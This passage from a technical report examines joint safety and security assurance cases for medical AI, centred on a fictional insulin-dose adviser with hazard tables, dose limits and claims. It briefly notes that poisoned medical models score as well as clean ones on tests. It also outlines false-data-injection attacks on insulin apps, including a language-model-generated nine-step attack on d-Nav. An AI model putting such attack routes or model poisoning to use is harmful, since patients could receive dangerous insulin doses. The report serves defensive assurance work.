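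Openness is harder to reconcile with security, because security engineers treat threat analyses as sensitive (*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, 2024). Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can give an attacker a "clear blueprint" of a system's weaknesses.

One compromise is to publish the claims and the general argument but keep details such as unpatched flaws in a restricted annex. Independent reviewers with access to both can check that the published part matches the annex. SSAF includes steps for restricting what the teams share, and the IET code calls for an open, learning culture that maintains "appropriate confidentiality", according to Vankeirsbilck in *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*.

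Keeping part of the case secret means fewer people can find mistakes in it. Secrecy is also a weak defence by itself, since an attacker can buy a second-hand pump and take it apart. The pump should therefore remain safe even if an attacker reads the whole case. Secrecy is more useful for giving the manufacturer time to fix a specific flaw.

### A British defence trial

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) hired a supplier to test how safety, security and human-factors work could fit together at the start of a project. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025) describes the result. The supplier extended an open-source tool that links users' tasks, hazards, attacks and requirements, then used it to write requirements for hypothetical software that would let soldiers track drone deliveries of ammunition, batteries and medicine on a mobile device.

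In about a week, the supplier produced a document with 23 requirements for human factors and safety and eight for security. Dstl had listed in advance what the document should consider. The requirements covered everything on the list about organisation, 69% of the items about equipment, 50% of those about training and none of those about military concepts and doctrine. Dstl attributes the gaps partly to limited time and limited access to defence experts.

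Some of the problems would also affect an assurance case. One requirement specified a type of encryption before anyone had decided how the system would communicate. Dstl warns that poorly chosen encryption can slow a system down and increase its users' workload. A better requirement would state what information needs protection and leave the choice of method until engineers understand the soldiers' tasks.

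Another requirement, that the drone detect GPS spoofing, was sensible but outside the scope of the tracking software. Dstl recommends passing such requirements to whoever is responsible for the wider system. Otherwise, the tracking team could reject the requirement as someone else's job, and the drone team might never hear of it.

The tool didn't prevent misunderstandings either. Members of the supplier's team were sometimes unsure how experts in different fields would interpret words such as "risk". One engineer couldn't use the tool, so others copied that engineer's contributions straight into the document, and some of the failures listed there didn't match those in the model. The trial shows that a small team can do the joint analysis quickly, but not that this works better than using separate teams. It also ended with a list of requirements, so nobody had to argue that a finished system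 met them.

### What AI adds

Safety engineers usually define what a component should do and then verify that it does it. This is difficult for a learned model because nobody fully understands how it produces its outputs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, general-purpose models pose another problem because their developers don't know where people will use them. A company that builds a medical tool on such a model therefore has to analyse the hazards itself.

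Bloomfield and Rushby are concerned that AI developers concentrate on the model and draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They say failures in modern aircraft have come from inadequate requirements and hazard analysis, not from poor verification of the software against its requirements. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A medical AI could likewise pass every test of its model and still give dangerous advice because the hospital sends it the wrong patient's results.

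They recommend Assurance 2.0, their own stricter approach to assurance cases. The developer first builds a positive argument, then looks for defeaters, then states which doubts remain and why they are acceptable. The last step is particularly useful for AI because some doubts about a learned model will probably remain however much it is tested. If a case can provide only weak assurance for the model, another component has to compensate, such as a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

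In a joint case, AI makes it especially hard to support the supply-chain claim that the delivered product is equivalent to the evaluated one. If a hospital uses a model over the internet, the supplier may be able to replace it overnight. Test evidence is also easier to undermine. In the laboratory attacks on medical AI, poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on exam questions, so a high score can't support a claim that nobody has poisoned the model.

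The University of York's BIG argument (2025), short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", also builds the safety case around the whole system and its setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical of recent work on the most advanced AI models. It objects to proposals to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a case is meant to explain why the evidence supports the claims. It adds that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, since safety and security cases have historically been separate. A developer who borrows the format of a safety case needs security expertise to fill it in, though that history is no reason to keep the two apart.

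### How little anyone has compared

None of the work described here compared teams that used different structures for the same system. The revised device case is an illustration, the coffee-cup case is a demonstration, and the evaluation of SSAF was partial. The interviews and surveys describe how people work, but not which way of working finds more hazards.

Expert opinion fills some of the gap. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which researchers showed experts a tool that combines models of faults and attacks. The participants had more experience in safety than in security, so they may have been better at judging the fault models than the attack models. Security experts at a car manufacturer also evaluated Mohamad's method for security cases favourably, but a method can suit a company's process without preventing attacks.

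ISO (2025) has issued a specification on assurance cases for the safety and security of health software, aimed at hospitals as well as manufacturers. Such guidance can spread before there is evidence that it works. A hospital that follows the specification may produce a better-organised case, but people can also trust a case too much because it is well organised. Johnson discusses research on "probative blindness", in which a safety activity makes people more confident without revealing much about real problems.

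To compare the structures fairly, researchers could give 30 small teams the same drug pump, with ten planted weaknesses that accidents, attacks or both could trigger, and randomly assign ten teams to each structure. They would count the weaknesses each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. A month later, they could announce a new vulnerability and measure how long each team took to identify the affected safety claims. This last test matters most for SSAF, because its links take time to create but should make updates faster.

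Until someone does this, developers have to choose mainly on practical grounds. A small company with one engineering team can probably revise a single case, if it brings in a security specialist to challenge it. Where separate teams already exist, or much of the security evidence is secret, two cases with synchronisation points seem more realistic. A written interface alone works best for a stable system with few connections, because the assumptions in the interface are less likely to change between reviews.

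## A worked example: an insulin-dose adviser

The dosing tool from the opening example, which recommended four units of insulin for a woman with normal glucose, is simple enough to follow from a joint analysis to an assurance case. The tool is fictional, as are its numbers and test results, which are not medical guidance. Only the findings from named studies are real.

In the insulin-dose adviser, a sensor on the patient's arm sends a glucose reading to her phone every five minutes, and the phone forwards it to a model on the manufacturer's server. The model predicts her glucose half an hour ahead. When her readings are steady, the prediction equals the latest reading. The app then recommends a correction dose of fast-acting insulin, one unit for every 2 millimoles per litre above a target of 6. Once a week, it also recommends a new background dose, the slow-acting insulin she injects every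 day, currently 20 units. The patient decides whether to follow the advice, and she works out her insulin for meals without the adviser.

### From losses to unsafe advice

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the *STPA Handbook*, starts with the harm to prevent and works back to its causes. STPA-Sec extends the method to attacks. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps, which are to identify the unacceptable losses, the hazards that could lead to them, the system's control actions, the circumstances in which each action is unsafe, and the constraints that would prevent the harm. Most of this work is the same for accidents and attacks. The main difference is that an STPA-Sec analyst also looks for ways someone could cause an unsafe action on purpose.

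The main losses the adviser could cause are death or injury from low glucose, which can happen within hours, and injury from high glucose, which usually takes longer. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to an automated insulin doser under development in Canada and also counted the loss of comfort, autonomy, efficiency and money. These losses matter for safety too, because some patients would stop using the adviser if it required a blood test before every dose.

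Two hazards can lead to the physical injuries. The adviser may recommend more insulin than the patient can safely take, or less than she needs.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The adviser sends a recommendation to the patient, and she injects insulin. The sensor then reports the change in her glucose to the adviser. The clinic sets her starting doses, and the manufacturer trains and updates the model. Analysts often leave out the training and updates. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and only two of them covered development as well as operation.

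The diagram also has to show how much choice the patient has in practice. Rismani and colleagues point out that an AI tool meant to support decisions effectively makes them if the organisation requires people to follow it. If the clinic tells patients to always inject the dose the app recommends, the analyst can't count their judgement as a safeguard.

The adviser's main control action is its dose recommendation, which can be unsafe in four ways:

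| Unsafe advice | Example | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Four units at a true glucose of 5.5 | A faulty sensor reads 14 | Someone changes the reading to 14 on its way to the phone |
| Too low | No insulin at a true glucose of 16 | The patient lies on the sensor, which then reads 6 | Someone replays yesterday's normal readings |
| Too late | Four units for a high level that has already come down | The phone loses its connection and still shows old advice | Someone holds back the readings and releases them two hours later |
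| Wrong patient | A dose based on her brother's readings | He connects his new sensor to her phone by mistake | Someone with a stolen clinic password links his sensor to her account |

The analyst then turns each row into a constraint. To prevent late advice, for example, the adviser must not use a reading more than ten minutes old, and the sensor must sign each reading and its time stamp with a secret key so that an attacker can't change them.

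*SAFE and Secure* describes a related method that also separates the effect of an error from its cause. All four kinds of unsafe advice in the table come from wrong or old data. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds guide words for tracing data through a system, so it suits a tool like the adviser.

The theft of readings violates the patient's privacy and can also make an attack easier. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, give the example of a glucose meter whose readings an attacker can change and a phone whose data the attacker can only read. If the attacker learns from the phone when the patient ate and how much insulin she took, they can invent plausible glucose readings, even though the phone's weakness seems minor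 on its own.

### Findings on real devices

Diabetes products have been recalled because of both accidental faults and possible attacks. Mitra and colleagues cite a recall of 126,271 units of an app because it could record the same glucose reading twice. Another recall covered more than 64,000 insulin pumps because an unauthorised person nearby could have connected wirelessly and changed the settings, though it was not prompted by a known attack.

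Mitra and colleagues did a desk analysis of 15 machine-learning devices and judged 11 of them open to false data injection. Five of the 15 were for managing diabetes, and they considered a wrong output from four of these potentially fatal. However, they had to guess the learning method for seven of the 15 devices because the manufacturer hadn't published it. Public information can be misleading even without a guess. For d-Nav, a real app that recommends insulin doses, they list reinforcement learning, while Elnawawy and colleagues, from the same research group, had listed two types of neural network. Elnawawy and colleagues also warn that a known attack on a learning method doesn't prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

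Mitra and colleagues used a language model to work out an attack on d-Nav in nine steps. The attacker enters the patient's home network through an unpatched router, intercepts the readings on their way to the server, and replaces them with values that make d-Nav's model predict high glucose. The patient or her pump then delivers too much insulin. The researchers didn't carry out the attack, and their method doesn't account for any safety margins the product may have.

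Elnawawy and colleagues tested part of such an attack, using a public glucose-prediction model and recorded data from six patients. They replaced normal or low sensor readings with high ones, and in some tests the model predicted high glucose every time. This is not very surprising, since the false readings could be as high as 27.7 millimoles per litre. The experiment also stopped at the prediction, so it did not include dosing software, which might have blocked the resulting dose.

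Hallajiyan and colleagues automated much of the search for attacks in a tool called SAMD. It extracts the technologies a device uses from its documents, looks up their known security flaws, and asks a language model which ones an attacker could use to inject false data. It then generates an attack scenario for each. The researchers tried SAMD on five devices, including d-Nav:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
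| Technologies named in the documents | Found all 30 |
| Known flaws retrieved | 165 |
| Flaws selected as usable for false data injection | 57 |
| Selected flaws that the researchers confirmed | 36 (63.2%) |
| Average accuracy of the attack scenarios | 95.3% |

The accuracy figure is the average of the scores for five devices, four of which scored 100% and one 76.5%. The lowest-scoring device accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios, so weighting each scenario equally lowers the accuracy to 89%, or about 32 of 36 correct. Two other language models judged the scenarios, mainly on whether the steps fitted the device and the flaw, and nobody tried them on the devices.

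The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 flaws that SAMD had rejected and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, SAMD could still have wrongly rejected about a dozen. It also retrieves only the ten most recent flaws for each technology, so it can overlook an older one that a patient never patched. SAMD is still useful because it produces a first list in minutes, and the researchers estimate that an analyst would need up to five and a half hours. For d-Nav, they confirmed only four of the nine flaws SAMD selected, so someone has to review the list.

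### Trees and guide words

Attack-fault trees show how accidents and attacks combine to cause a hazard. Suppose the adviser compares the sensor with a separate fingerstick meter before it recommends a large dose, as in the miniature assurance case near the start. A dangerous dose then requires either an attacker who controls the phone or falsely high readings from both devices at once. If each device reads falsely high once in 1,000 uses and they fail independently, both will do so once in a million uses.

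*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes a version that keeps the two kinds of likelihood separate. The analyst gives the double fault a probability of one in a million and the attack on the phone a rating such as "difficult". If a sensor fault coincides with an attacker who blocks the fingerstick check, the analyst records both the probability of one in 1,000 and the rating of "difficult", and doesn't have to invent a single value that combines them.

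The software in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* builds attack-fault trees semi-automatically and can update them while the system runs. It assigns probabilities to attacks using public scores that predict whether anyone will exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a year, but these scores don't measure the chance that someone will attack this patient. The trees also can't directly represent the state of the system, which matters here because a safe dose depends on how much insulin is still active from the previous dose.

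Factories and power plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) instead. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team combines the properties of each part of the system with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". For the glucose reading, "more" means a falsely high value, and "other than" could mean another person's reading. In a security-extended HAZOP, the team also asks who could cause each deviation.

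*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies HAZOP to cyber risks in one part of a hydropower system, then arranges the results in a bow-tie diagram, which links causes to consequences and shows the barriers between them. The analysis could identify what might go wrong but could not estimate how likely an attack was. A company that already has a HAZOP can add attacks to it without starting again. STPA-Sec seems better suited to the insulin-dose adviser because some of the adviser's dangers develop over several rounds of advice, injection and new readings.

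### Controls that work whatever the cause

A dose limit can work even if no one knows whether a fault or an attacker made the dose too high. But the developer has to test each limit against the worst case it still allows.

Suppose the adviser requires a fingerstick reading before it recommends more than three units. This catches the false reading of 14, which would lead to four units. But if the attacker changes the reading to 12, the adviser recommends three units without a check. Three units lower glucose by about 6, which is more than the patient's true level of 5.5. The limit therefore needs to be much lower. With a limit of one unit, her glucose would fall to about 3.5, which is low but usually treatable with sugar. The limit must also apply to the total over four hours, or the adviser could recommend one unit every few minutes. But with this limit, any steady reading above 8 requires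 a fingerstick.

If the two readings differ by more than 20% of the higher one, the adviser withholds its advice. Otherwise it uses the lower one, so an attacker can't use the tolerance to increase the dose but can still reduce it. If the patient's true level is 15 and the sensor reports 12, the adviser recommends three units instead of 4.5.

The background dose needs a different limit because it changes gradually. A rule that no weekly adjustment may exceed 10% sounds cautious, but seven increases in a row give

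$$20 \times 1.1^7 \approx 39 \text{ units}$$

which is a rise of 95%. Seven reductions of 10% would cut the dose to 9.6 units, less than half. A faulty sensor could cause either change without ever breaking the weekly rule.

The developer therefore adds a cumulative limit of 20% above or below the last dose that the clinic approved. From 20 units, the adviser can raise the dose to 22 and then 24, but no further until the clinic approves a new dose. The limit has to be measured from the clinic's dose. If it were measured from the adviser's own last recommendation, or if reinstalling the app reset it, it would not prevent a gradual rise.

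A small program on the phone, separate from the model, enforces these limits. For any correction dose above one unit, it also calculates the dose that the lower of the two readings justifies, subtracts the insulin given in the previous four hours, and blocks the proposed dose if it exceeds the result.

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in a system that controls an insulin pump. It lets users choose any learned model, but a simple calculation limits how far the model's doses can depart from a safe baseline over three hours. In simulations with 21 virtual patients, the normal model kept glucose in the recommended range 88% of the time. When the researchers made the model give ten times the right dose, time in range fell to 0%, and the patients had low glucose throughout. With the limit applied to the same model, time in range was 78%.

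The limit had little effect on the normal model in ordinary use. However, simulated patients are weaker evidence than real ones, and only one person used the full system for their own insulin. The threat model also excluded tampered sensors. The safe baseline uses the same sensor as the learned model, so a false reading could cause errors in both.

Venugopalan and colleagues added another check, which compares the patient's glucose with what the system expected. If glucose falls faster than expected by at least 1.7 millimoles per litre per hour, the system stops giving insulin. The check works whether the cause is exercise or a pump needle in a vein, as long as the sensor readings are correct.

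The adviser's last control is a printed card that doesn't depend on the phone or the sensor. Each patient's card, issued by the clinic, lists the most correction insulin they may inject at each fingerstick reading and the highest background dose. At a reading of 5.5, it allows no correction insulin. An attacker who controls the phone can't change the card or the number on the meter's screen, but these protect the patient only if the patient looks at them.

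### The claims and their evidence

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a safety case for an artificial pancreas that focuses on the glucose-prediction model. The adviser's case gives more space to the parts around the model. The manufacturer is small and has one engineering team, so it writes a single case for safety and security:

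- **Top claim:** In home use by trained adults, the adviser's recommendations do not lead to serious harm, even if an attacker controls the sensor's signal or the model.
  - **Analysis:** The developer has found the important ways in which the advice can become unsafe.
  - **Correction dose:** The adviser never recommends more than one unit in four hours without a matching fingerstick reading, or more than that reading justifies.
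  - **Background dose:** The recommendation stays within 20% of the clinic's approved dose, and the patient can tolerate a change of that size until the clinic's next check.
  - **Card:** At least 95% of patients refuse a dose above the limit on their card.
  - **Fallback:** Patients can dose safely from a written plan when the adviser gives no advice.
  - **Changes:** The manufacturer reviews the case whenever a fault, attack or update might affect it.

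The evidence for each claim is different, and the developer decides in advance what would refute it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Two teams working separately found 34 causes, 20 of which both teams found | An important cause that neither team listed |
| Correction dose | No failures in 3,000 tests with faulty sensors, or in two weeks of attempted attacks by outside testers | One dose above the limit |
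| Background dose | A proof that the program keeps to the 20% limit, tests of reinstallation, and clinicians' judgement that 20% is tolerable | A dose outside 16 to 24 units, or serious harm from one inside |
| Card | In a simulation, 170 of 200 patients refused an excessive dose | A refusal rate below 95% |
| Fallback | 100 patients used the written plan for a weekend without serious harm | More serious harm than the clinic's limit allows |
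| Changes | In two rehearsals, staff identified the affected claims within a day | A relevant report that nobody reviews within a day |

The 3,000 tests suggest that similar sensor faults would get past the check less than about 0.1% of the time. The claim about attackers rests on the outside testers. The proof covers only the limiting program. When Venugopalan and colleagues used mathematical proofs to check their own system, they found nine bugs, all in seemingly less critical parts such as the user settings. This is a good reason to test reinstallation as well.

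The card claim has failed, because only 85% of patients refused the dose and the target was 95%. The developer had wanted the top claim to cover an attacker who controls the phone, but the card is the only protection against one. Lowering the target after the test would defeat its purpose, so the developer leaves this attacker out of the top claim, adds the assumption that nobody else controls the phone, and keeps the card as an extra precaution.

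### Three events that reopen the case

In the first event, the sensors in one batch drift until they read 2 millimoles too high. When one patient's true level is 8.5, her sensor reads 10.5. The difference is 19%, so the adviser accepts both readings and uses the lower one. Her correction dose is right, but the weekly calculation uses only the sensor, so the adviser raises her background dose to 22 and then 24 units, where the cumulative limit prevents further increases.

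The drift went unnoticed because it stayed within the 20% tolerance and exceeded no other limit. The developer has to reconsider the tolerance and ask clinicians whether 24 units is still safe for someone who needs 20. The patient replaces the sensor, and the clinic puts her back on 20 units. The manufacturer decides whether to switch off the weekly adjustments for everyone with that batch.

The manufacturer can detect such a drift by comparing sensor and fingerstick readings from many patients. If individual differences typically vary by 1.5, the average of 400 is accurate to within about 0.15, so even a shift of 0.5 would be noticeable. The comparison would also detect an attack that altered many patients' readings by a similar amount, but not an attack on one patient.

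In the second event, a researcher discloses a flaw that lets a malicious program take over the adviser's phone app. Nobody has reported an attack, but it is no longer safe to assume that nobody else controls the phone. The fingerstick comparison and the dose limits both run on the phone, so an attacker could bypass them, leaving the card as the only safeguard.

Suspending the adviser also has risks. Suppose that manual dosing would cause three extra cases of severe low glucose per 100,000 patients per day, and that an attack would harm the 15% of patients who ignore the card. Continuing is then safer only if attackers reach fewer than one patient in 5,000 per day:

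$$\frac{3/100{,}000}{0.15} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

With 50,000 users, that is ten patients a day, and a popular malicious program could reach more patients within hours. The manufacturer's safety lead, advised by the security lead, therefore suspends the adviser until a patch is ready. Clinics decide which patients need extra help in the meantime. The fallback claim also has to be reopened, because the clinic tested the written plan with 100 patients and 50,000 now need it at once.

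Hallajiyan and colleagues suggest running SAMD again after a product's release to check for new flaws. This could help the manufacturer find them early, but the manufacturer also needs a way for researchers to report flaws that aren't yet public.

The third event is a new version of the model that predicts glucose better on average. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use can change an AI system faster than its safeguards change. The developer runs the old and new models on 10,000 recorded cases and finds 12 in which the new one recommends at least one unit more insulin than the old one. A clinician reviews those 12 because the new model could be better on average but dangerous for a few patients.

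If the limiting program and its connection to the model haven't changed, the dose-limit claims can stand. The manufacturer's review board decides whether to release the update, and the regulator may also have to approve it. The board should release it to a few hundred patients first. It should also reopen the case if clinics want to give the adviser to children, even if the software stays the same.

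| Claim | Drifting sensors | Flaw in the phone app | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Stands, if the list includes drift | Reopens | Reopens |
| Correction dose | Reopens, because of the tolerance | Reopens | Stands, if the limiting program is unchanged |
| Background dose | Reopens, because 24 units may be unsafe | Reopens | Stands, if the limiting program is unchanged |
| Card | Still below target | Still below target, and now the only protection | Needs a new test if patients stop checking it |
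| Fallback | Stands | Reopens, because everyone needs it at once | Stands |
| Changes | Reopens if the manufacturer noticed late | Reopens if the manufacturer noticed late | Reopens if the update skipped the review |
| Who decides on continued use | Manufacturer for the batch, clinic for each patient | Manufacturer's safety lead | Review board, and the regulator if required |

### The claims with the weakest support

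The fallback claim rests on one weekend in which none of 100 patients came to serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3% per weekend, which would mean about 1,500 serious injuries if all 50,000 patients had to use the written plan for a weekend. The volunteers also knew the test was coming and had time to read the plan.

The analysis may also have missed some causes. One team found 30 and the other 24, with 20 in common, so together they found 34. If every cause were equally easy to find and the teams' chances of finding it were independent, the total would be about 30 × 24 / 20 = 36, so only about two would be missing. But the causes that one team overlooks are probably harder for the other team to find too, so the real total could be much higher.

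Patients need either better training in using the card or a replacement for it that doesn't depend on their attention, such as an insulin pen with its own dose limit. Until then, an attacker who controls the phone could injure some patients, and the case depends on nobody gaining that control.

The clinic's approval is the least tested part of the case. The cumulative limit allows a 20% increase each time the clinic approves a new starting dose, so four approvals could more than double the dose ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). A busy nurse may approve most requests after a glance at the glucose chart, which comes from the same sensor that gave the adviser wrong readings. The developer could test this by mixing requests based on drifting sensors into a simulated morning's work and counting how many of those the nurses approve without asking for a fingerstick reading.
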